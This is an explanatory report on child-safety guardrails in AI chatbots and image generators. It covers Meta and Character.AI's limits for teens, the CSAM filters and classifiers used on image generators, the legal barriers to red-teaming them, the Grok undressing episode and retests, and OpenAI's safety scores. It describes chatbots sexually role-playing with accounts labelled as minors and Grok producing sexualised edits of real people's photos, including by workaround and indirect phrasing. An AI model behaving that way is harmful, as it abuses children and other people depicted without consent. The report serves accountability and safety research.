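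The developer therefore has to change the document first, then relabel old examples, retrain the model and its classifiers, and rewrite the tests, because deleting a paragraph doesn't alter a model that has already learned from it. At the end of August 2025, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also restricted which characters teenagers could use.

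In October Meta announced parental controls, planned for early 2026, that would let parents block all characters or particular ones and see summaries of the topics their children discussed. In January 2026 the company announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters on its apps until it had built a new version.

People outside a company can rarely tell whether a chatbot's harmful reply came from a bad rule or a filter that missed something. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* recounts that The Wall Street Journal had earlier found Meta's chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with accounts labelled as underage. Under the rules Reuters described, explicit scenes with a child were a guardrail failure, but the romantic talk that might lead up to them was permitted, and would have remained so if a developer had fixed only the explicit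 scenes. Anyone who read the rules could have spotted this fault before a child used the product, so there is a good case for showing such rules to child-safety specialists before release.

### What young users lose when a feature disappears

The main objection to a ban is that it takes chatbots away from teenagers who have come to rely on them. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported Character.AI's ban but warned that some children might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had died. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she points to cases where suicidal behaviour followed the sudden loss of a chatbot. Setzer's mother came to believe that something similar had happened to her son. He became despondent after she took away his phone, and she later understood this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief.

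The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when a company changed or withdrew a companion. It compared what people wrote on the related Reddit forums before and after each change. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately afterward. Several of these increases, including the one in expressions of suicidal thoughts, were larger when the change cut users off more completely from the companion.

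This evidence is a reason to take Halpern's warning seriously, but it doesn't measure the harm done by the under-18 ban. The main results combine all 30 events, most users of these forums give no reliable age, and writing about suicide is different from attempting it. Teenagers may also be largely missing from such data. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), another study of Reddit posts about the loss of AI companions, found very little discussion of safety measures aimed at minors. The day before the ban took effect, the California Department of Public Health told families that experts were still assessing its likely effects (*State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth*, 2025).

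*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, reports that some users accepted limits on sexual material but objected to losing comfort and creative writing along with it. Replika, a companion app for adults, removed only erotic role-play in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Users described losing a partner, and the company began restoring the feature within weeks, according to *Me and My Bot* (2026). Removing a single feature can therefore cause grief, and a company that depends on its users may reverse the change when they object.

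How a company withdraws a feature probably matters. Do and colleagues found worse immediate reactions on several measures when users got less help with the transition, and they cite an experiment in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss. Character.AI gave nearly four weeks' notice, reduced the daily hours and offered lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media argued that the company should have reduced teenagers' access more slowly and connected those in distress with clinicians.

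The other objection is that teenagers will move to apps with fewer guardrails. Some users clearly do switch. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users on Reddit, has a category for posts about leaving for other platforms, including tools that users built to help each other switch. But it doesn't count how many left, and people also leave for reasons unrelated to the ban. Without knowing how many teenagers moved and where they went, we can't tell whether the ban made them safer overall.

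These objections apply to different people. Grief over a lost character affects teenagers who already have one, and a longer transition with more support could ease it. A child who signs up after the ban never forms the attachment, unless they form one on another app.

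## How image generators are kept from making sexual images of children

A ban on companion chat does not protect a child whose photograph someone else gives to an image generator. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the offender was someone in the child's life. Strangers also use such images to blackmail children, and classmates use them for bullying.

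OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the safety report for an image generator released in April 2026, describes guardrails at several points. Classifiers screen the written request and any uploaded picture, and another check examines the generated image before the user sees it. Other guardrails act earlier, when the developer trains the model, or later, when the company reports a user. Most of them run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a model that someone has downloaded.

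### Filtering the training data

An image generator learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet. Before training, the developer can remove CSAM by comparing the pictures with lists of known abuse images and running classifiers on the rest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes using safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce" harmful content, though no filter catches everything in a collection of that size.

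The best-known failure came to light in December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to more than five billion captioned images. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Developers had trained versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular free image generator, on parts of the dataset. LAION, the German nonprofit behind it, withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The new version helps developers training new models, but it can't change models that were already trained on the old one and shared.

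Companies now look for CSAM in training data, and in 2025 they sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports of material they had found there. These reports show that CSAM still gets into the data.

Removing every abuse image from the training data would still not be enough, because a generator can combine concepts it learned from separate images. For example, a model can draw an astronaut riding a horse after training only on separate pictures of astronauts and horses. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce a sexual image of a child, even if all its training data was legal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies the law on AI-generated CSAM, notes that models trained on explicit imagery can make realistic new explicit images on consumer hardware.

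The developer therefore has to remove the adult sexual material as well, or leave pictures of children out of the dataset. In April 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Stability AI and others committed to separating the two, under principles written by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. However, a model trained without nudity may draw the human body badly, and one trained without pictures of children can't illustrate a picture book.

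Filtering matters most for models that people can download, which lack the later guardrails. It makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. Offenders can retrain a downloaded model on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law.

### Screening the request

When a user asks for a picture, a text classifier scores the request before the generator runs. It blocks openly abusive requests using little computation, before any illegal image is made. It misses abuse that isn't evident from the wording. A request to change the clothes in a photograph may be harmless or abusive depending on who is in it, so the system also has to examine the photograph.

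### Uploaded photographs and the limits of hash matching

The oldest check on uploads is hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program computes from an image, and copies of the same image produce the same or a very similar code. Analysts at organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, confirm that an image is illegal and add its hash to a list. A company can then check uploads against the list without holding the illegal images. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

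The list contains only pictures that someone has already found. A newly generated image has no earlier copy, so its hash matches nothing on the list, however explicit it is. The British border force has the same problem when it scans travellers' phones against a police database. The UK government acknowledges in its factsheet that a phone holding only new abuse images would pass the scan.

Hash matching is still useful for uploads because many offenders start from existing abuse images. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 145,000 reports of people using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, and more than 30,000 of people trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file with written instructions. NCMEC doesn't break these reports down by how the companies detected the files.

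An ordinary school photograph won't be on a list of known abuse images. To protect the child in it, a classifier has to recognise that the picture shows a real person, or a child, and the system has to apply stricter rules to what the user wants done with it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) notes that the company also uses a classifier from Thorn to look for CSAM. Recognising a child doesn't reveal what the user intends, since most people who upload a picture of a child want something like a birthday card.

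A developer can avoid having to guess a user's purpose if it limits uploads. When OpenAI introduced its video generator Sora 2, it restricted all video uploads and the use of photographs showing realistic people, and set stricter thresholds for content involving minors, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2*. But such a limit also stops the parent making the birthday card.

### Refusals by the model

In a chatbot, a language model often receives the request first and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. The model can apply its safety training to the whole conversation, including a photograph and an earlier remark about who is in it, while a simple classifier might check only the latest message. As with text, this training sometimes fails. A downloaded image generator usually has no language model in front of it.

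### The finished image and the problem of age

Only the last check before the user sees a picture examines what the generator made, so it can catch a sexual image that came from an innocent-looking request. OpenAI has described using a CSAM classifier at this stage, together with a second model that reasons about whether the image breaks the company's written policies.

The system has to determine whether the image is sexual and whether it shows a child. Determining whether someone is a child is much harder near 18. People's appearance changes little between 17 and 19, and two people of the same age can differ more than that. If an age estimator is typically wrong by three years, it may put a 19-year-old at 16 or at 22. An invented person has no date of birth, so the classifier can estimate only how old the figure looks, and human reviewers may disagree about that.

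A developer can allow for errors in judging age by treating anyone who looks under 25 as a child, which would catch nearly all 17-year-olds but also block many pictures of adults. Alternatively, the developer can block every sexual image, whatever the apparent age. Mistakes about age then do much less damage, because the system only has to recognise sexual content. A generator that permits sexual images of adults has to get the age right every time, which is one reason the rules for Grok, discussed in the next section, mattered so much.

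The layers are also likely to miss the same difficult cases, such as a figure who could be 16 or 20, so together they give less protection than they would if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the prompt classifier and the final check each miss 5% of abusive attempts. If their errors were unrelated, 25 attempts in 10,000 would get past both. Because their errors are likely to overlap, the real number would be higher.

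### Reporting to NCMEC

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The center makes the reports available to the police. A report can lead investigators to the person who made the image, and sometimes to a child that person is abusing.

How much a report helps depends on what the company puts in it. NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of them, which contained nothing investigators could act on. More than 200,000 of the others didn't give enough detail to show how the person had used AI.

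Companies also rarely label AI-generated images when they submit them to NCMEC. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted them had marked just over 11,000, although the form has included an option to do so since October 2023. The label matters because police need to know whether there is a child to rescue. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that investigators increasingly struggle to tell synthetic images from photographs, which makes labeling harder.

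### Why developers can't test these guardrails directly

Red-teaming an image generator for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is legally risky because a tester who succeeds has created CSAM, which is a crime even if the purpose was to prevent more of it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they want to test for this. It says developers therefore can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that a change has worked. After a safeguard fails, a company may have to release a patch without testing it on the request that got through.

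The UK has begun to remove this obstacle. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to create a legal defence for testers they authorise. The defence can cover checks on whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images of adults, and whether someone built or adapted it to do so. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make breaking the rules an offence punishable by a fine. When the government announced the plan in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, it expected to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF.

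The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make regulations, Parliament approves them, and ministers then authorise particular testers. The government doesn't appear to have published any regulations. The Act also permits testing without requiring it. Some campaigners wanted more from the start, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The IWF is still calling for a law requiring companies to build systems that can't produce CSAM.

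The same Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make or possess a model adapted to produce CSAM. The official text still shows that section as not in force. Without the testing defence, the offence would add to the risk for an investigator who obtained such a model to study it.

In the United States, Pfefferkorn has argued for a similar protection, known as a safe harbour. Under her proposal, described in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, federal authorities would let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. She repeated the call in The New York Times after the Grok scandal. According to Newser, she compared the issue with computer security, where the Justice Department began protecting good-faith researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

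A safe harbour for testing helps only companies that want to find faults in their models. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, supports Pfefferkorn's proposal but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. That is a good reason to require testing as well as permit it, though a requirement would expose more testers to material known to harm the people who review it.

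Until the law changes, developers have to rely on indirect tests. They can send prohibited requests to the prompt classifier with the image generator switched off and count how many it blocks. They can check whether the generator can make sexual images of adults, because a model that can't is less likely to make them of children. An organisation that may lawfully hold CSAM could run a developer's classifier on real examples and return only the scores. In *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, the Tech Coalition, an industry group, advises testers to stay within the law while imitating how offenders misuse systems.

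These tests examine each part of the system separately. The generator might never produce a sexual image of an adult in testing and still produce one of a child in a situation nobody tested. A high score for the prompt classifier doesn't show how well it handles requests whose meaning depends on a photograph.

### What the counts measure

The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

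The comparison with 2025 exaggerates the longer-term growth, because 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that year, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). But 3,443 of these were videos, and the percentage increase in the UK government's factsheet implies only about 13 videos the year before. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to 4,500. The figure for the first half of 2026 is still high, at close to the total for all of 2024.

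The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Reports more than doubled while the number of images and videos rose by 14%. The two rates differ because one report can contain a single picture or hundreds.

Neither number is a count of children. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that the same child may appear in many images. Some creators make large sets showing one child. The totals also leave out images that nobody found or reported, and they don't show which generator made a picture. Tech Policy Press notes that many of the images come from open-source models, so a rise in the IWF's total isn't evidence that the guardrails on ChatGPT or Gemini have got worse.

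NCMEC's figures are even easier to misread. Its AI-related reports rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but excluding Amazon's reports, the 2025 total was a little over 400,000. Only about 7,000 of those 400,000 involved users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM. The rest include uploads of existing abuse images, material in training data and attempts to generate CSAM. Attempts blocked by a guardrail can also be reported, so better detection would raise the total.

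The count closest to children's own experience comes from Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken offline. It received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI. The figures also leave out children who never learn of an image or are too ashamed to report it.

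## Grok's sexualised images and the restrictions that followed

Investigators often can't tell which generator made an abusive image. Grok is an exception because its account on the social network X posted millions of sexualised images around New Year 2026. Outsiders could count them and see what changed each time xAI, which makes Grok and owned X at the time, added a restriction.

### A photo editor in the replies

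xAI had allowed some sexual images since August 2025, when it added a "Spicy" mode to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Elon Musk, who controls the company, later described the rule as allowing upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real people, roughly what an R-rated film might show, according to Wired's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*. To apply that rule, the system has to decide whether a person is real and whether they are an adult. As the previous section explained, it can't reliably judge the age of an invented figure who looks about 18.

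Fifteen groups called for an investigation of Grok Imagine on 15 August. At the time, the generator was part of a standalone app that had some barriers to using real photographs, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026).

In late December Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any picture on the platform with one click. They could also tag Grok's account in a reply to a post and describe the change they wanted, and the account would publish the altered picture. Users didn't need permission from the person who had posted the original.

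Grok's images were public by default, whereas users of a standalone chatbot have to choose to share what they make. The European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images between 25 December and 1 January, along with 20,000 of the images it produced. Its report *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that in 95% of cases, people had tagged Grok in a reply to somebody else's post. Simple requests worked without users having to bypass any safeguard, and everyone reading the thread could see what to ask for and that it worked.

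On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account published more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026). Grok's one-click image feature was only days old, so the fourteenfold rise doesn't show how much Musk's post contributed.

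*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording that had no purpose except to undress or degrade someone. The researchers had searched by keyword, which probably made their sample more repetitive than abusive requests in general. Even so, a basic list of blocked phrases would have stopped many of them.

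### How many images, and how many of children

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The British nonprofit took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. It judged that 101 of the sexualised images likely showed children, which scales up to about 23,000.

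The sample was large enough that sampling error would change the estimate of 3 million by only about 1% either way. The estimate for children, 23,000 images, is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, or about 20% either way. Over eleven days, 23,000 images is an average of one every 41 seconds.

Errors in judging age may have been larger than the sampling error. The researchers used an AI-assisted process to find possible images of children, then checked by eye whether each person was "clearly under the age of 18". The report's 95% accuracy score measures how well an AI tool recognised sexualised images, not how well anyone judged age. Human reviewers would not have seen images of children that the process missed, and requiring the person to be clearly under 18 would exclude many 16- and 17-year-olds. Both problems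 make the estimate too low, although reviewers may also have mistaken some young-looking adults for children.

The 23,000 images are not all child sexual abuse material. The researchers counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualised, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. They didn't examine the requests or the original photographs, so they couldn't say how many of the images were altered photographs of real children. Like the IWF's totals, the figure is not a count of children.

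In early January, the IWF reported finding sexualised and topless pictures of girls aged 11 to 13, allegedly made by Grok, on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach. The IWF considered these pictures clearly illegal, unlike anything it had found from Grok on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). Counts of public posts on X therefore leave out the most serious material.

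Other measurements support this scale. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Their figure is lower partly because it leaves out men and children. AI Forensics analysed 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, some of them younger than five. That 2% is four times the share the Center for Countering Digital Hate found, but it includes fully clothed children.

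### What each restriction closed

The first apparent admissions were posts generated by Grok, not company statements. AI Forensics dates one apology to 28 December, for sexualised images of two girls aged roughly 12 to 16. On 2 January, Grok's account referred to "lapses in safeguards". Grok generates an apology in the same way as any other reply, by producing text that fits the request, so these posts are not evidence that xAI's engineers had found a fault or begun to fix it.

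On 3 January Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The next day, X's Safety account promised to act against illegal content. The warning may have deterred some users, but the tool still worked as before. The warning also covered only illegal material, and many countries have no law against a picture of an adult in a bikini. CIR collected its hour of abusive requests three days later.

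X then limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January depending on the source. In AI Forensics' data, verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had continued at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues also report a large drop.

The restriction blocked non-paying users from the tool, but subscribers could still make the same pictures. CIR saw one advantage in this, since paying users are easier to identify and to keep out after a ban. But the limit did not cover Grok's website, which required no login or payment. A CIR employee uploaded a childhood photograph of themselves there and obtained a version showing the child in a bikini, without submitting any identification. On 9 January, CIR analysts also found, in just 15 minutes, two workarounds that people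 were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok. CIR reported both to X, and they still worked when it published its findings.

The most substantial patch came on 14 January, when X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied worldwide, even to paying users. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that X blocked requests to generate new images of this kind only in places where they are illegal. X did not publish a list of those places. A regional block normally depends on where the user is, so a user in a country that allows these images could still generate them of a girl in a country that bans them.

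On X itself, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics measured this around the time of the announcement, so some of the drop must have come from the subscriber limit or from filtering that X had already begun. Conger and colleagues found that in the following week Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This suggests that xAI had blocked particular garments more effectively than it had blocked sexualised edits of people's photographs in general.

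Grok's own app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private. Blocking requests to one account doesn't change the model that produces the images, so people may still be able to misuse it by another route. xAI also supplies its technology to other companies. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that someone made sexual images of them with an app that relied on xAI's model but was separate from Grok and X, according to OPB's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). If they are right, the January restrictions on X would not have prevented those images from being made.

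The restrictions also did not remove pictures that Grok had already published. X said it was taking down child sexual abuse material and non-consensual nudity, but on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on the platform, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X deleted a post, anyone with the direct link could still open the picture. Some of the remaining images may have been swimwear pictures that X didn't consider illegal.

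### Retests after the January block

Reuters carried out the only retest with published counts. Nine of its reporters, all adults, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In the first batch, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In the second, on 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the full figures.

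Reuters couldn't determine why the rate fell. With samples this small, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing, so the lower rate is weak evidence of an improvement.

In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first batch, the reporters had told Grok that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. A model with effective safety training should refuse these requests most readily, because it doesn't have to infer the user's purpose. Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times across both batches. Its other failures to produce the requested image included error messages and pictures of different people, which don't show that a guardrail had worked.

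Reuters tried the same or nearly the same prompts it had given Grok on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. Their developers had therefore already built safeguards against these requests. Reuters didn't ask any chatbot for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its success rates apply only to milder images.

Other newsrooms ran smaller tests, also with adults' photographs, and got similar results. LBC reports that the Guardian found Grok Imagine still undressed fully clothed women in images after the announcement, and that X hadn't said whether the block covered the standalone app. Briefly's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* recounts how a male reporter at The Verge uploaded pictures of himself and had Grok remove his clothes in the app, on the website and through the chatbot's interface on X. He didn't pay,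 and the website didn't ask him to create an account. Neither test establishes how often the safeguards failed, but they show that the problem extended beyond Reuters' prompts.

AI Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations between ordinary users and Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity. It reported in an update that as late as 19 January it was still finding images and videos from Grok Imagine that appeared to show minors, and that it had passed them to French regulators. This is the most direct evidence about children from the days after the block, but users may have made some of the material before the 14th, since 19 January is when the researchers found it.

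Three days later, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". The assessment covered the app, the website and the account on X, and criticised Grok's age checks and content moderation. Apple's store listed the app as suitable from age 13.

None of these newsroom tests used a child's photograph. Testers who used one would have risked committing a crime if the safeguard had failed, for the reasons given in the previous section. CIR's test with a childhood photograph involved only one person and came before the 14 January block. The published retests therefore show that Grok continued to sexualise photographs of adults, but not how often it would have refused to sexualise a child's. The failures with adults still matter for children, because a system that refuses every sexualised edit of a real person protects children without having to estimate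 anyone's age.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of famous women that users had made with Grok Imagine, some of them photorealistic. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also covered the finding. Users had learned to describe scenes indirectly instead of asking for them outright, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some of the material became unavailable after Wired contacted xAI. The examples show that the new limits had gaps, but not whether such images had become rarer. Canada's privacy commissioner said that month that he had not yet seen evidence that the limits worked.

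### What the rise in CyberTipline reports measures

Reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, to NCMEC's CyberTipline rose 88% in a month, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes a complaint by Oregon's attorney general that cites these figures as evidence that Grok's safeguards were inadequate.

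The timing is consistent with a link to Grok, but the total includes every kind of suspected child exploitation on X, much of which may be unrelated to Grok. In an April letter to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Fernández (2026), who leads xAI's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that xAI had submitted just over 127,000 reports so far that year. Even if xAI sent all of them in January, about 93,000 of that month's reports must have come from X Corp.

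The increase may also include repeat reports. By 10 January, xAI had resubmitted old reports on 28,255 users with information the originals lacked. If it sent many of these in January and the CyberTipline counted them again, the increase overstates the number of new cases. More thorough detection could also have raised the total.

xAI had to resubmit the reports because investigators could use so few of them. It sent more than 135,000 in 2025, and more than 90% were initially unusable because they said too little about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). That left fewer than 13,500. This share applies to xAI's reports for the whole of 2025, before the resubmission, and not to the combined figures for December and January. No source gives a usable share for those two months.

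Accounts differ on how readily xAI corrected the problem. Fernández wrote that the company promptly arranged a meeting when NCMEC complained in late 2025. According to the committee's summary of NCMEC's account, NCMEC staff met xAI at the company's headquarters but then had to take the matter to X Corp. before xAI resubmitted the reports.

Fernández wrote that every report in 2026 included fuller information, such as internet addresses that help locate a user. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, NCMEC later confirmed that xAI and seven other companies had significantly improved their reporting.

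### The company's account in November 2026

By November, xAI had become part of Musk's company SpaceX and been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. When Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November, the renamed company issued a long statement calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent". *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contrasts the statement's serious tone with Musk's first response in January, when he laughed at the altered pictures.

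The company blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". AI Forensics' finding that simple requests were enough contradicts this for the images that flooded X. The explanation is more plausible for explicit material involving children, because CIR found people using workarounds to make it. The company said its protections were designed to refuse requests for explicit images of minors or real people, and a bikini picture might not count as explicit. Its explanation could therefore be right about the worst images, but it doesn't account for the millions of others.

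The Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* reports that Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok. Definitions differ here too. The estimate of 23,000 images doesn't contradict him, because it includes children in swimwear and the researchers didn't count nudity separately. But Maruf's *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* reports that in July 2026 his own company sued a user for allegedly using Grok to turn non-sexual photographs into child sexual abuse material, so xAI was by then alleging that its safeguards had failed in at least one case.

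In the statement, the company also said it "acted promptly". The subscriber limit came about 11 days after use of the editing feature surged, and the block on editing real people came 16 days after the surge. By the time of the subscriber limit, Grok had posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images. Sixteen days is quick for retraining a model, but xAI could have switched off the editing feature at once. The consumer groups had also warned it in August.

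Finally, the company said that its classifiers "screen every prompt before an image is generated" and check every output afterwards. These are two of the standard safeguards described in the previous section. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate versions of both, and Virginia alleges that the company removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The company didn't say in its statement when the screening began, what thresholds the classifiers use or how often they miss an abusive image.

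## How OpenAI changed ChatGPT, and what its own test scores show

OpenAI has published much more about how well its safeguards work than the company behind Grok has. Between August 2025 and September 2026 it made six main changes to how ChatGPT handles distressed or young users, and released test scores for most of the models involved. The scores clearly improved soon after the Raine family sued, then rose and fell from one model to the next. OpenAI designs and runs these tests itself and keeps changing them, so the same model can score 91% in one report and 84% in another.

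### Thresholds and routing

The first change, which OpenAI announced in August 2025, was the retuning of classifier thresholds mentioned earlier. OpenAI did not publish the old or new thresholds, or say how many additional dangerous messages the system caught afterward.

Thresholds are hard to set because messages that show suicidal risk are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain any sign of suicidal thoughts or intent. The lower threshold in the earlier example caught 90% of the messages from people at risk and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. If 0.05% of messages came from people at risk, only about one in 23 flagged messages would be a correct flag. OpenAI accepts some false alarms for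 this reason, and warns that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

In September 2025 OpenAI began routing some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. OpenAI's reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, is that its reasoning model applies safety guidelines more consistently. Unlike the default model, which starts its reply at once, a reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it can review the conversation and determine which rules apply.

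Scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) support the choice of a reasoning model for conversations about self-harm. On difficult requests for self-harm instructions, the reasoning model's replies broke no policy 97.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the default model of August 2025. Both did badly on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, where the reasoning model scored 46.6% and the default model 25.1%.

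OpenAI then retrained the default model, and its score on those last conversations rose to 94.4%, twice the reasoning model's. By that measure, sending a delusional user to the reasoning model would now have made a bad reply more likely. A developer that uses routing therefore has to recheck which model is safer for each kind of conversation whenever it changes either one. Routing also doesn't help users whose distress the system fails to detect.

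### The retrained model of 3 October 2025

To retrain the model, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies to users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI trained the model on this material and made the retrained version ChatGPT's default on 3 October.

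OpenAI reported the results for suicide and self-harm in four ways:

| What OpenAI measured | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use that fell short of the desired behaviour | 65% fewer (estimate) | GPT-5 as of 15 August |
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | 91% compliant, up from 77% | The previous GPT-5 |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies in hard conversations | 52% fewer undesired replies | GPT-4o |
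| Long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong | Over 95% "reliability" | No earlier figure given |

The 65% reduction is relative, and OpenAI didn't publish the rate it started from. If 10% of replies in these conversations had fallen short before, 3.5% still would, whereas a starting rate of 1% would have dropped to 0.35%. The measure also counts every reply that did not fully comply with the guides as a failure. A reply that omitted a helpline could count the same as one that helped someone plan their death, so the figure doesn't show whether the worst replies fell by as much.

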